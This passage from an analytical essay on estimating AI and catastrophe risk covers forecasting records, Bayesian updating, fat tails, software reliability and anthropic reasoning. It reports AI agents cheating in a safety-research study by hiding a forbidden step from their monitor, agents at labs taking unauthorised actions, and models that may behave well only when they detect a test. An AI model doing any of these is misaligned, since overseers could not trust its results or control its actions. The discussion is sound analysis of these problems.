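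Whether this refutes Yudkowsky depends on what he predicted, which is hard to establish. The reviewer complained that most of his argument depends on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". If the list is only about systems much more capable than today's, a helpful assistant in 2026 doesn't contradict it, but no evidence from 2026 can support it either.

Several readers disputed the verdict. One argued that danger may arrive suddenly even if capability grows smoothly, because a series of models could each seem harmless until one is just capable enough to deceive its testers and escape their control. Another said that companies' methods of looking for bad intentions rely on models being unable to hide them, and that models are becoming better able to do so.

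The longest dispute was about Yudkowsky's prediction, which looked testable, that the skills people want from AI will readily extend to skills they don't want. The reviewer called this wrong because companies spend billions of dollars training AI in particular skills, and it improves at those much faster than at anything else. A critic replied that models trained to be good software engineers have also become good lawyers, and that software engineering is itself a dangerous skill because it speeds up AI research. Both thought that someone with experience inside an AI company could help settle how far training in one skill improves others.

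One reader recalled that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about when AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This was one of the few questions on which both men had committed to a prediction in advance, and it was about AI capability rather than safety.

### Can AI help to make AI safe?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more recent candidate for a good surprise in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests, and asked AI agents to find ways of training them out of small language models. For each kind, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five tests. The score on each test was the share of the gap that training closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric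 mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero.

For all ten behaviours, models trained with the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models kept most of their general ability. The agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the optimizer's curse may inflate it.

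If the result holds up, it bears directly on the race between capability and safety, because it suggests that AI can speed up at least some safety research. It is less clear whom the result surprised. One critic of the spring reassessment had claimed that nobody knows how to make an AI good at alignment research, meaning research into getting AI to do what people intend. Chen and colleagues offer a way to do this for failures that existing tests can measure. But the critic was mainly thinking of conceptual problems with no agreed test, which the study deliberately left out.

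The study also had a small piece of bad news, which was that the monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The rate doesn't include any cheating the monitors missed.

### Actions nobody authorised

The most prominent bad surprises came between July and September 2026, when the public learned that agents at several AI laboratories had taken actions that nobody had authorised. These disclosures count against the reassuring spring reassessment, whose author had written that the classic failures of control were not appearing in practical use. They don't overturn all of it, because an agent can exceed its authority and still stop when told to, and early theorists most feared that agents would refuse to stop.

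None of the survey questions described above covered how likely such events were. The closest was about OpenAI's autonomy rating, which concerns what a model can do rather than what it will do without permission. There is also no count of the uneventful runs, so the incidents show that unauthorised actions happen but not how often.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release, is harder to classify as good or bad. If a company withholds a model because its tests found a fault, the fault is bad news, but the tests working and the company acting on them is good news. A pessimist can reply that the good news only covers faults that tests can find. The delay to the product line was short. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by Thanksgiving.

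### Why both sides claim the record

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic, accused people who worry about AI of trying "to have the evidence both ways" by treating bad behaviour by an AI as evidence that safety is hard, but not treating good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He accepts that someone might treat neither as evidence and use the bad cases only as illustrations, but thinks anyone who learns from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones.

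Bayes' rule supports him, but it doesn't require good and bad behavior to change an observer's beliefs by the same amount. Suppose she gives even odds to two theories, one that AI is dangerous and one that it is safe. If AI is dangerous, a new system still has an 80% chance of behaving well, because serious trouble starts only with more capable systems. If AI is safe, the chance is 95%. When the system behaves well, her probability that AI is dangerous falls from 50% to about 46%. When it behaves badly, that probability rises to 80%, so she is right to react more strongly to bad behavior.

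But good cases add up. If ten systems in a row behave well, and each is independent evidence, her probability for the dangerous theory falls to about 15%. One bad case would then raise it to about 42%. Successive models from the same few companies are far from independent, so ten good models should have a smaller effect than this. Still, a pessimist whose probability hasn't changed at all after years of mostly good behaviour must think that behaviour was just as likely under the dangerous theory as under the safe one.

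Some pessimists think today's systems aren't representative of the later ones that matter, because a system too weak to gain anything from rebelling will behave well whatever its goals are. The same reasoning would stop them from using the incidents of 2026 as evidence about those later systems, unless they can explain why bad behaviour carries over and good behaviour doesn't. Carlsmith thinks the good behaviour is real evidence about systems somewhat more capable than today's, which people could use to make the next generation safer. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of AI systems smarter than people.

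A good forecasting record doesn't settle the question either. Optimists cited Christiano's record against Yudkowsky's, but by November 2026 Christiano was deeply alarmed himself. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until safety and security are much better. Christiano can be right that progress is gradual and today's systems are useful, and still conclude that the danger is close.

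More scored forecasts would help, and AI may soon supply them. An AI system won a leading forecasting tournament in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Developers can test such a system on old questions by giving it only the information available at the time. But someone first has to write safety questions with clear answers.

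Yudkowsky has bet on at least one such question, a September 2022 prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would look inside a language model and find a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to scientists in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25%. Even here, a "no" could be bad news for safety, if researchers still can't read the models, or good news, if the patterns they found were simple and familiar.

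## Does doubt about a model make extreme outcomes more probable?

People usually have to estimate the probability of extreme outcomes from a model instead of past cases, because such outcomes are rare. Doubt about the numbers in that model tends to make the extremes more probable, even when each number is as likely to be too high as too low.

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises people who assume that an unprecedented catastrophe must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. Its example is twenty coins, which will all land heads less than once in a million tries. That is right for fair coins, but if someone tosses the coin of unknown bias from the earlier example twenty times, the chance of twenty heads is 1 in 21. Twenty tails are just as probable, and the chance of an even split falls from 18% with fair coins to 5%.

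The doubt has moved probability from middling outcomes to both extremes. The author correctly replies that evidence can justify a very low probability. For example, if a thousand earlier tosses had split evenly, the chance of twenty heads would return to about one in a million.

### Averaging over an unknown spread

Suppose an engineer thinks the peak pressure in a machine follows a bell curve with a known average and a standard deviation of exactly one unit. Under that model, the chance of a pressure more than four units above average is about 3 in 100,000.

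Suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If it is 0.5, the chance of exceeding four units is practically zero. If it is 1.5, the chance is about 3.8 in 1,000. The average is 1.9 in 1,000, about sixty times the original 3 in 100,000. The two errors don't cancel out because a chance that small can rise by much more than it can fall.

In practice she would estimate the spread from earlier runs. Weitzman (2009) explains the general method in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. She starts with a prior over possible spreads. A common choice makes the prior density proportional to 1/s, where s is the spread, so that her conclusions don't depend on the units she uses. She updates this prior on her data and then averages the bell curves, weighting each by the posterior probability of its spread.

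The result is a curve called Student's t. It resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, which make extreme values much more probable. With this prior, the curve's "degrees of freedom" equal the number of runs, and fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails. The table applies if the typical (root-mean-square) deviation in her data was one unit.

| What she knows about the spread | Chance of exceeding the average by more than four units |
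|---|---|
| Its exact value | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30 runs | 2 in 10,000 |
| 10 runs | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| 4 runs | 8 in 1,000 |

Part of the increase comes from the t curve being wider overall. But even if she rescaled the four-run curve to a standard deviation of one unit, the probability of a result beyond four units would still be 2.4 in 1,000. A measurement's stated uncertainty is also an estimate, so this effect may be one reason Bailey found so many measurements that differed by more than five times their stated uncertainty.

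### Errors about errors

An estimate of the spread has a margin of error, and so does the estimate of that margin. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, work out what happens when this continues for many layers. At each layer, the spread is equally likely to be multiplied by 1 + a or by 1 − a. On average, each layer multiplies the variance by

½ × (1 + a)² + ½ × (1 − a)² = 1 + a²

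With a = 0.2, ten layers multiply the variance by 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.48. The chance of exceeding four of the original units rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 7 in 1,000. For a bell curve with the same variance, the chance would be only about 5 in 10,000.

The final spread is narrower than the original in 62% of cases, because a 20% rise and a 20% fall together multiply it by 0.96. But the widest 17% of cases account for about 98% of the probability of an outcome beyond four units.

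If the errors are the same size at every layer, adding layers increases the variance without limit, however small the errors are. If the first error is 20% and each later one is a tenth smaller than the one before, the variance levels off at 1.23 times its original value. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012) draws the same distinction, and argues that in either case a thin-tailed curve is justified only if one can rule out the higher-order errors in advance.

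Taleb and Cirillo accept that people with a long track record may stop after a few layers of error, but want them to admit that stopping is a judgement. Continuing is also a judgement, because nobody has data on the tenth layer, so the infinite variance comes from assuming that the errors never shrink.

Large relative increases can also sound alarming even when the outcome remains improbable. With 10% errors at each of 25 layers, an outcome ten units above average becomes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ times as probable. (Taleb and Cirillo's text gives the error as 1%, but that figure matches 10%.) Its probability is still about 3 in 100,000.

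### When do wider tails favour pessimism?

In these calculations, doubt about the model widens both tails equally and leaves the average unchanged. If the engineer gains £1 million for each unit above the average and loses £1 million for each unit below it, the expected gain is zero however wide the spread is.

The result changes if gains have a ceiling. Suppose outcomes more than one unit above average bring no further benefit. Her expected loss is then about £83,000 with a spread of one unit and about £396,000 with a spread of two. Doubt is also a reason for pessimism if losses grow faster as outcomes get worse, for example if a slightly high pressure damages a valve and a very high one destroys the building.

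The effect of widening a curve also depends on where disaster lies on it. Someone who already expects disaster should usually think it less probable when her curve widens, like the pessimist in the earlier example, who became more hopeful about the builders after doubling her range. So fat tails are a reason to worry more about outcomes that looked very improbable, but not a reason to think disaster is likely.

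### The dismal theorem

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, combined an unknown spread with steep losses. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. C is future consumption after climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1, and Y is the natural logarithm of C. People don't know the spread of Y and learn about it from a finite amount of data.

Weitzman assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, in proportion to C^−η. The number η measures their aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them. The amount people should give up today to provide one certain extra unit in the future is

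E[M] = β × E[C^−η] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β discounts the future and E means the expected value. If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, this amount is finite. If Y follows a t curve, it is infinite.

The total has no limit because, as Y falls, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster than the probability density shrinks. Suppose η is 2 and the t curve has four degrees of freedom and a scale of one unit. When Y drops from 10 units below average to 11, the value rises 7.4 times but the density falls by only 37%, so their product grows 4.7 times. The product keeps growing further out. Under a bell curve, the same step would divide the density by about 36,000, and the total would be finite.

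Extremely good outcomes are just as probable as extremely bad ones, but they can't compensate for them, because an extra unit of consumption is worth very little to people who are already extremely rich. The pessimism comes from this assumption about the value of consumption, which matters more when the spread of outcomes is in doubt.

An infinite answer would be useless for policy, so Weitzman adds a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation cannot survive. He derives this minimum from λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of destruction. If λ is 100, for example, people would give up about 1% of their consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction. The dismal theorem is that, for any finite amount of data, E[M] grows without limit as λ grows. For a fixed λ, however, more data brings E[M] closer to its true value.

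Weitzman averaged 22 published studies of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He allowed for further warming from gases that thawing soils would release, and estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures, which reflect the science of 2007, "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

He took the theorem to mean that climate policy should resemble insurance against catastrophe. Economists were then arguing about how heavily to discount the future, and he thought the tail might matter more. He put the burden of proof on analysts who leave the tail out. He said the theorem supported more caution about emissions, but he didn't know how much more.

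### How much does the theorem prove?

Nordhaus (2010), an economist who had built leading climate policy models, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Robert Pindyck objected that an extra unit of consumption can't be infinitely valuable. If its value has an upper limit, he argued, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as strict a policy as a fat-tailed one. Antony Millner also thought the assumed value of consumption was the theorem's weakest point.

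Weitzman had anticipated this objection and agreed that limiting the value of consumption or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity. But the answer may then be a very large number that depends on where one puts the limit, and nobody knows where to put it.

A simple case from his paper shows the problem. Suppose there is a probability q of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and η is 2. The share of consumption that society should be willing to give up to remove the risk works out as

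qλ / (1 + qλ)

If q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, the share is 83%, as Weitzman reports. If λ is 100, it is 33%, and if λ is 10, it is about 5%. All three answers are finite but would lead to very different policies. The example also supports Pindyck, because it uses one known probability and no fat tail, and the value society places on survival drives the result.

Another problem with a very high λ is that it would also justify enormous sacrifices to prevent other catastrophes. Weitzman lists asteroids, pandemics, strangelets and "runaway computer systems", among others. Some remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power, may also carry some risk of catastrophe.

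He answered by comparing how much people know about each danger. Astronomers have good data on asteroid orbits and past collisions. Genetically modified crops are reassuring for a more general reason, which is that countless mutations have already occurred in nature and few of them spread. He thought people had neither kind of knowledge about climate change. This is a sensible way to rank dangers, but it relies on evidence about each process, so the theorem alone can't justify equal pessimism about all of them.

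Critics can also argue that people will learn about a danger in time to change course, a possibility the two-period model mostly ignores. Weitzman agreed that learning could help, but replied that the climate responds to emissions over centuries, so the warning may come too late. He also noted that waiting has some value, because money spent on clean technology is hard to recover if the danger turns out to be small. The argument that people will learn in time is weak for a process that does all its damage at once, like the feared ignition of the atmosphere in 1945.

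Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particulars. The basic idea is still sound despite these replies, because limited data leave the tail uncertain and the tail can matter a great deal. But the claim that the tail must outweigh every other consideration depends on a value for survival that nobody knows how to set.

### Six uncertain steps

Second-order doubt can also be an argument for optimism. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* starts from Joe Carlsmith's model, in which an AI catastrophe requires six things to happen. For example, it must be hard to give AI the right goals, and a misbehaving system must gain enough power to disempower humanity. Bates asked 42 people to estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

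He then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the products were below 3%, and their geometric mean (calculated from odds) was 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. The method comes from a paper on why we see no alien civilisations, which pointed out that the average estimate of their number can be large even if there is a good chance that none exist.

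Suppose a disaster requires six independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The six probabilities then have 64 equally likely combinations.

| Steps with probability 0.8 | Combinations | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 26% |
| 5 | 6 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.41% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.006% |

The median risk is 0.41%, and 42 of the 64 combinations have a risk no higher than that. But the mean risk is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, nearly four times as high. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the seven most dangerous combinations.

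Someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs the mean risk. Suppose the disaster would cost £1 billion, and £10 million would prevent it. At the mean risk the expected loss is £15.6 million, so the precaution is worth buying. At the middle risk the expected loss is only £4.1 million, so the precaution looks like a waste. The middle figure is misleading because, across 64 such processes, one for each combination, the risks add up to exactly one expected disaster, costing £1 billion, while protecting all 64 would cost £640 million.

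The spread matters if people can find out which combination they face. In this example, they would buy the precaution only when at least four steps had a probability of 0.8. Their average cost, including the remaining risk, would fall from £10 million to about £5 million, so a study that settled the question would be worth up to £5 million. This supports Bates's advice to spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as 1.6% in the meantime, since the simple average of his simulations was about 9.6%.

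Bates preferred the geometric mean partly because some forecasters use it to combine different people's estimates. But few of the 5,000 products are any one person's estimate, since each mixes answers from up to six people.

### What if the steps are connected?

Mixing the answers also assumes that they are independent. In the worked example, suppose a single unknown fact sets all six steps' probabilities to 0.8 or all six to 0.2. The risk is then either 26% or 0.006%, and the mean is 13%, more than eight times the earlier figure. Dependence can also lower the mean. If exactly three steps always had a probability of 0.8 and the other three 0.2, the risk would be 0.41% in every case.

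The survey answers do seem to be connected. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates reported that ten of the 42 people gave at least one probability below 10%, and that three of them did so for three or more steps. If the 19 answers below 10% were scattered at random among the 42 people, we would expect about 0.3 people to have three or more. Bates agreed that some people seemed more optimistic in general, but thought the main conclusion still held.

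It survives only in part. When he multiplied each person's own six answers together, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, but the simple average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% he began with. People's answers can be connected even if the steps themselves are not, since an optimist may be wrong about all six. But that is a reason to keep her answers together, because learning that she was wrong about one step should reduce trust in her other five answers.

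The direction of Bates's result also depends on the model's assumption that a disaster requires every step. Suppose instead that safety requires six independent successes, each with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. The mean chance of safety is then 1.6% and the middle case is 0.41%, so using the middle case makes disaster look slightly more probable, at 99.6% instead of 98.4%. We can't tell which of these two models is right by considering our doubt about the six probabilities.

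## What can be learned about a process that cannot be tested safely?

Engineers usually judge a machine's reliability by running it many times and counting the failures. When a process is too dangerous to try, they have to rely on tests of something safer, arguments about the design, or the absence of a disaster so far. These are substitutes for a record of real runs, and even a perfect record proves less than people tend to expect.

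### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose a machine has run n times without failing. If an engineer started with a uniform prior over its failure probability, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next run will fail.

She may also want an upper limit on the failure probability. If that probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, n successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

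| Runs without a failure | Chance that the next run fails | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |

Demonstrating a risk ten times smaller takes ten times as many test runs, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that 4,602 runs without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, while 95% confidence would take about 3,000. This assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the test cases come up as often as they would in real use.

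For a machine that runs continuously, the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. A commonly quoted standard for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Yet the standard is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

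Testing many copies of a system at once reveals failures sooner, but not soon enough when the required failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a standard of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

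Testing is more feasible for systems that seldom have to act. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli point out that systems that receive inputs less often usually need more time for each one.

### Where else could confidence come from?

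Littlewood and Strigini show that if an engineer knows almost nothing about a program before testing it, and it then runs for t hours without failing, she should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. A test of 1,000 hours without a failure therefore justifies expecting roughly another 1,000, so if she finishes the test believing that the program will probably run for a million hours, she must have more or less believed it when the test began.

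She might base that belief on the faults her team has already fixed. But tests tend to reveal the most frequent faults first, so progress slows. In one military-style command and control system, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimated wait. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

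A good record for the team's methods doesn't help much either. If ten earlier products all met the standard, Laplace's formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance of doing so, which is far too low for an airliner. A mathematical proof that the program is correct may contain an error or rest on a wrong description of the program's surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini add that if we learned a proof was wrong, the failure rate could still be anything from very low to very high, which is again the problem of the fallback probability.

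Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, a given pair of versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose the pair actually fails together once in 10 million hours, because some inputs are hard for every team to handle. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineer could easily conclude that the system was a thousand times safer than it is. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program were run on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

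### Treating doubt as certain failure

In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which relied on software to protect the reactor in an emergency. The original requirement allowed the software to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it had to act. Experts disagreed about whether the evidence was strong enough. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because the station had a simpler backup system.

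Some of the reasoning at the time seems to have been that if assessors are fairly confident in 1 in 10,000, they can safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out when this is valid. Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that she is 1 − x confident that the failure probability is below y. They look for the worst set of beliefs that fits her statement. In the part she is confident about, the failure probability is as high as it can be, namely y. In the doubtful remainder, failure is certain. The chance that the system fails on the next demand is then at most

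(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Researchers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. It is the earlier formula for flawed arguments with a fallback probability of 1.

If x and y are both 0.0005, the assessor is 99.95% confident that the system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. She can then claim a failure probability of 0.00099975, or just under 1 in 1,000. Half of this comes from the failure rate she accepts and half from her doubt. To claim 1 in 1,000 using the Sizewell argument, she would need 99.91% confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

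Few assessors are that sure. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a nuclear case study. Three thought it very likely to fail. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, and their answers as a whole implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100. The conservative formula would turn the same 90% confidence into a failure probability of about 11 in 100, because it uses only that one point from their beliefs and assumes the worst about the rest.

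Successful runs reduce this pessimism quickly. The next table uses calculations by Bishop and colleagues for an assessor who starts with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.05%.

| Successful demands | Failure probability she may claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% |

A single success rules out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails fairly often, and further successes make that improbable too. But the claim never drops below 0.05%, because the method places all 99 percentage points of her confidence at exactly that figure. She can claim a lower figure if she is willing to say that the system may have no faults. For example, if she gave 90 of those points to a perfect system, 1,000 successes would bring the claim down to about 0.003%.

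The built-in pessimism is reasonable when the assessor has no idea how bad things would be if she were wrong, the standard is modest, and she can soon add real runs to her evidence. It has little downside in that case, and it keeps her from treating "fairly sure" as "certain".

Before testing begins, the formula cannot give a probability smaller than the assessor's doubt, x, so no claim can meet a standard stricter than that doubt. Supporting a risk of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did. If nobody can safely try the process, the assessor also stays in the top row of the table. If she keeps at least a 0.1% doubt about anything new, the formula allows no claim below 1 in 1,000, whether she is assessing a particle collider or a bicycle bell.

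The failure probability an assessor can claim depends heavily on the assumption that the process is certain to fail if she is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an assessor who is sure that she is not wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they think such a limit is harder to defend. In the example where x and y are both 0.0005, the failure probability if she is wrong would then be at most 5% instead of 100%, and she could claim about 0.000525, close to her original 0.0005. Engineers may be able to justify such a limit for a familiar design, but in the first run of a new process, an overlooked mechanism could push the failure probability above it.

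The claim also applies to only one demand. If the assessor treats her figure of 1 in 1,000 as an independent risk on each demand, she will calculate a 37% chance that the system survives 1,000 demands. But in her worst case, the system either is certain to fail, and does so on the first demand, or has a 1 in 2,000 risk of failing on each demand. This gives it about a 61% chance of surviving all 1,000. Bishop and colleagues warn that assumptions chosen to be conservative about one question may not be conservative about another.

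### When the test differs from the real run

Testers of a dangerous process usually have to change something, such as its size or its surroundings. The worth of passing such a test depends on how much more probable a pass is if the process is safe than if it is dangerous. This is the likelihood ratio

P(pass | safe) / P(pass | dangerous)

The new odds of safety are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the test result gives no evidence about safety, however realistic the test looks.

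Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her seal stiffens in the cold. In a warm workshop, seals with and without this weakness both pass 95% of the time, so after a thousand warm tests her estimate should still be 10%. In a cold chamber, a sound seal passes 95% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. A pass there is 4.75 times as likely if the seal is sound, so a single pass lowers the probability of the weakness to 2.3%.

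A test can be informative without resembling the whole process, as long as it resembles the part that might go wrong. Before Castle Bravo, bombarding a small sample of lithium-7 with fast neutrons could have revealed the danger without an explosion, but someone would have had to suspect lithium-7 first. More precise measurements of lithium-6 would not have revealed the danger.

If the engineer can't rule out that all her tests miss the same danger, there is a limit to how much she can learn from them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a process is dangerous and, independently, a 10% chance that none of her tests can detect the danger. If the tests work, a dangerous process will eventually fail one. After a very long series of passes, either the process is safe, which had a 90% chance at the start, or it is dangerous and the tests can't detect it, which had a 1% chance. The probability of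 danger has then fallen from 10% to about 1.1%, and more tests of the same kind can't lower it further. She would learn more from a test with different weaknesses.

Engineers of physical systems can often work around the problem by testing under harsher conditions than they expect in use. A bridge that holds twice its maximum expected load will probably hold normal loads too. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, this reasoning requires a known source of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly. Software usually has neither, because a particular combination of inputs can make it fail even when heavier use does not.

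An AI system may also notice that it is being tested. Researchers have found that some language models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and some models have written in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The ratio would fall below 1 if a safe model made occasional mistakes and passed 95% of the time, while a dangerous model took more care during tests and passed 99% of the time. Each pass would then be slight evidence of danger. But recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is deceptive, since it may behave the same way in real use. Testers who can tell when a model suspects a test can compare its behaviour then with its behaviour at other times.

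### Is survival evidence of safety?

Life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years. If we treat each year as a trial, the 3/n rule suggests that catastrophes that sterilise the planet happen less often than about once every 1.3 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that this gives a false sense of security. No observers survive the sterilisation of their planet, so any observers would find no such catastrophe in their planet's past, even if such catastrophes were common.

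Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on our own survival. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and astronomers can see stars about 10 billion years old. The difficult case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive. But if it happened often, few regions of space would last long enough for planets to form late in the universe's history, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets form, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that natural sterilising catastrophes strike less than about once in a billion years.

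Adrian Kent, who had earlier criticised the strangelet bounds, points out a gap in this argument in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so its formation date provides no evidence about the rate. The argument works only if the catastrophe can also ruin the place where a planet would later form. An asteroid can't do this but vacuum decay could, so the objection is weaker for vacuum decay. The longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date mainly for that case.

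Their limit does not cover dangers that arise only with new technology, such as engineered microbes. They do extend it to particle accelerators, because they argue that nature produces similar collisions at least 1,000 times as often, and get an annual risk below 1 in a trillion. Kent replies that the factor is only ten under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven safety review, which would make the limit 1 in 10 billion per year.

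### The anthropic shadow

Smaller catastrophes raise a related problem, because they sometimes leave survivors. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses the example of an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose there was a 50% chance of such an eruption in our past, and a 10% chance that humans would survive it. Among 100 planets like ours, 50 have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and humans survive on 5 of them. So people exist on 55 planets, and only 5, or 9%, have an eruption in their geological record.

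People on these planets who took their records at face value would, on average, greatly underestimate how often eruptions happen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. The "shadow" is the part of history that nobody could have survived to see.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that, given that we survived, the true rate is probably higher than the record suggests. But he argues that our survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and that the two effects cancel out.

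Suppose a geologist considers two theories equally likely. The chance of an eruption was 50% under the first and 10% under the second. As before, humans survive an eruption 10% of the time. She finds no trace of an eruption.

| | If the chance was 50% | If the chance was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | 55% | 91% |
| No eruption in the record, given survival | 90.9% | 98.9% |
| Both | 50% | 90% |

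If she considered only the middle row, the clean record would lower her probability for the 50% theory only from 50% to 48%, which is the shadow. But the top row also favours the 10% theory. Multiplying the two rows gives 50% and 90%, the chances of no eruption under each theory, and her probability for the 50% theory falls to 36%. She would have reached the same answer by ignoring the selection effect. If she had found traces of an eruption, the 10% chance of surviving it would have applied equally to both theories and cancelled out.

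*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky is linked to past catastrophes. Over many simulated histories, observers who still had a blue sky would tend to misjudge the rate of catastrophes. But someone who already knows the planet's history learns nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky. Ćirković and his co-authors are therefore right about the average error of survivors when the rate is fixed, but a geologist has to estimate an unknown rate from a known history.

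Survival can be evidence even though nobody could have observed the alternative. A patient who wakes after an operation has some reason to think it was safer than she had feared, although she couldn't have observed her own death. It is harder to decide how to describe the evidence. In a large enough universe, observers will almost certainly exist somewhere even if catastrophes are common, so their existence is little evidence that catastrophes are rare. But the survival of this particular planet is much more probable if catastrophes are rare. The case for Thomas's view is that people normally use the most specific evidence they have, and anyone who wants to discard some of it needs a reason.

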